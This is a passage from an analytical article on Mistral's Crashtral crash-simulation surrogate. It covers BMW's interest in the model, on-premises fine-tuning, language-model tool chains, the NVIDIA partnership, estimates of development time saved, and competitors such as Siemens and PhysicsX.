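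Auffray reports in *Sur l'IA industrielle, BMW repense l'analyse des crash tests* that BMW is already integrating the model and is considering aerodynamics, robotics and production as later uses. Mistral (2026) also presents crash simulation as a starting point.

The archive could also be valuable for training a surrogate, if BMW kept the detailed fields that training requires. Storing three coordinates for each of 20 million nodes takes about 240 megabytes at 4 bytes per number, so 50 moments of one crash take 12 gigabytes. A petabyte would hold about 83,000 such crashes, more than the 55,049 that Mistral simulated for Crashtral. But if BMW runs 2,000 simulations a week, it would fill a petabyte in about ten months, so either its typical files are smaller or it deletes much of the detail.

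Mistral trained Crashtral on data it generated from public vehicle models, not on this archive. Dotson describes the training data as "petabyte-scale", so it could be confused with the archive. Faisal does not list BMW among the companies testing Crashtral.

### Running and adapting the models in-house

Carmakers guard the designs of unreleased vehicles closely, so many won't send them to an outside AI provider. Mistral therefore offers to install its models on a customer's premises, in a private cloud or on equipment at the factory. Dotson reports that carmakers will be able to run Crashtral inside their own infrastructure and train it further there. Once the weights are released as planned, a company can test the model before it signs a contract.

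The hardware needed is modest for a large manufacturer. According to Razzaq, one H200 GPU is enough to train the 358-million-parameter version on a mesh of 30 million nodes, and four can handle 60 million. Training memory grows in proportion to mesh size, so a customer can estimate how much memory a finer mesh would need.

VentureBeat describes Forge, Mistral's service for adapting models, as a platform on which companies train custom models on their own data, and lists ASML and the European Space Agency among its early partners. Once Crashtral's weights are released, customers will be able to work with Mistral's staff to fine-tune the model through Forge while keeping control of their data.

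Crashtral needs fine-tuning before it is useful for a new vehicle. A carmaker can start at once if it has suitable past simulations; otherwise it would have to run some first. Simulating 100 crashes would cost about $22,000 at cloud prices, excluding solver licences and Mistral's own fees, if each took the 7,000 core-hours estimated earlier for an industrial mesh.

### Language models that operate simulation tools

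Mistral wants to connect its physics models to its language models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, spoke at the summit of "delegation loops" that combine the two, according to VentureBeat. For example, an engineer might ask for a lighter bumper beam that passes the frontal crash test. A language model would turn the request into limits on weight and deformation, change the beam's dimensions in the CAD file, run a surrogate such as Crashtral, and use the result to revise the design. After repeating this process, it would send the best candidates to a conventional solver.

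Ito and colleagues' pedestrian protection workflow is a published example from outside Mistral. A language model takes the engineer's instructions and coordinates the other components, including the surrogate and evolutionary search described earlier and a geometry program that reshapes a base model to match the chosen parameters. A second AI model that interprets images helps compare the resulting shapes. With an average R² of 0.87, the surrogate has a typical error of about 36 percent of the spread between designs, so the final choice still needs a full simulation.

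A chain of tools also adds errors unrelated to the surrogate. The language model might misread a constraint or use the wrong units, and the surrogate would still return a plausible result. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes about 82 percent of its runs (0.98¹⁰) without a mistake.

Mistral's collaboration with NVIDIA, announced on 21 October 2026, is meant to develop such workflows further. Mistral contributes its software for generating training data and building physics models, along with Mistral Large 4, a language model that has about a trillion parameters and can also process images. NVIDIA contributes CUDA-X, a collection of GPU computing libraries, and Warp, a tool for writing simulation code in Python. The companies also plan to connect Mistral's models to Omniverse, NVIDIA's software for building 3D scenes.

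Faster data generation may matter most, since training simulations account for nearly all the cost of a new surrogate. The companies also describe a closed loop between simulation, model development and design, which could mean that the software runs new simulations where the surrogate is least certain and then retrains it. The announcement gives no speed or accuracy figures, and apart from the planned benchmarks, it mostly describes intentions.

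### From three years to two

Brandstetter's suggestion to Dotson that car development could fall from three years to two is a company forecast. It assumes more than his estimate that crash simulation takes up about 30 percent of that time, as a simple formula shows:

time saved = T × s × r × (1 − 1/k)

T is the total development time, s the share spent on crash simulation, r the part of that share the model can take over, and k the speed-up for that part. With T at 36 months, s at 0.3 and a very large k, the results are:

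| Part of crash simulation time taken over (r) | Months saved |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10.8 |
| 50% | 5.4 |
| 25% | 2.7 |

Even in the first row, part of the forecast saving would have to come from elsewhere. For example, better designs might require fewer prototypes, and Dotson expects fewer designs to need reworking after physical tests.

The formula also assumes that the launch date depends on crash work. If other teams are still working on the battery or the production line, finishing the crash simulations early won't bring the launch forward. And part of the 30 percent may be time engineers spend interpreting results, which faster predictions don't shorten. BMW evidently considers that time worth reducing, because its project with Mistral is aimed at analysis. Finally, a team might use the faster predictions to examine more designs, as Mistral recommends, and finish no sooner.

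### Competing products

Manufacturers can buy or build similar tools elsewhere. Siemens combines AI with its Simcenter simulation software, and Siemens Energy's use of it overlaps with Mistral's idea of a digital twin. Its engineers use sensor data from existing turbines to set the thermal boundary conditions of a model that helps predict how long the parts will last. Siemens acknowledges that earlier models of this kind could predict stress and deformation but couldn't transfer what they had learned to another model. Mistral claims to have made progress on this problem, and its best evidence is Crashtral's results across eight vehicles.

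PhysicsX, a younger company, has a product similar to Mistral's. It sells physics AI software for the whole engineering process, and its customers' industries overlap with four of Mistral's five sectors. It is working with Siemens and NVIDIA on power infrastructure for data centres. Luminary's SHIFT-Crash competes more directly with Crashtral, though its training data come from a single car.

NVIDIA is a competitor as well as a partner. It develops the aerodynamics models DoMINO and GeoTransolver and publishes a recipe for training crash surrogates, so a manufacturer with its own machine-learning engineers may not need Mistral. Mistral's advantage would be that it offers physics models and language models together and installs them on the customer's premises. Siemens has the advantage that it can supply both the solver and the AI, whereas Mistral has to fit its models to whichever solver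 the customer already uses.
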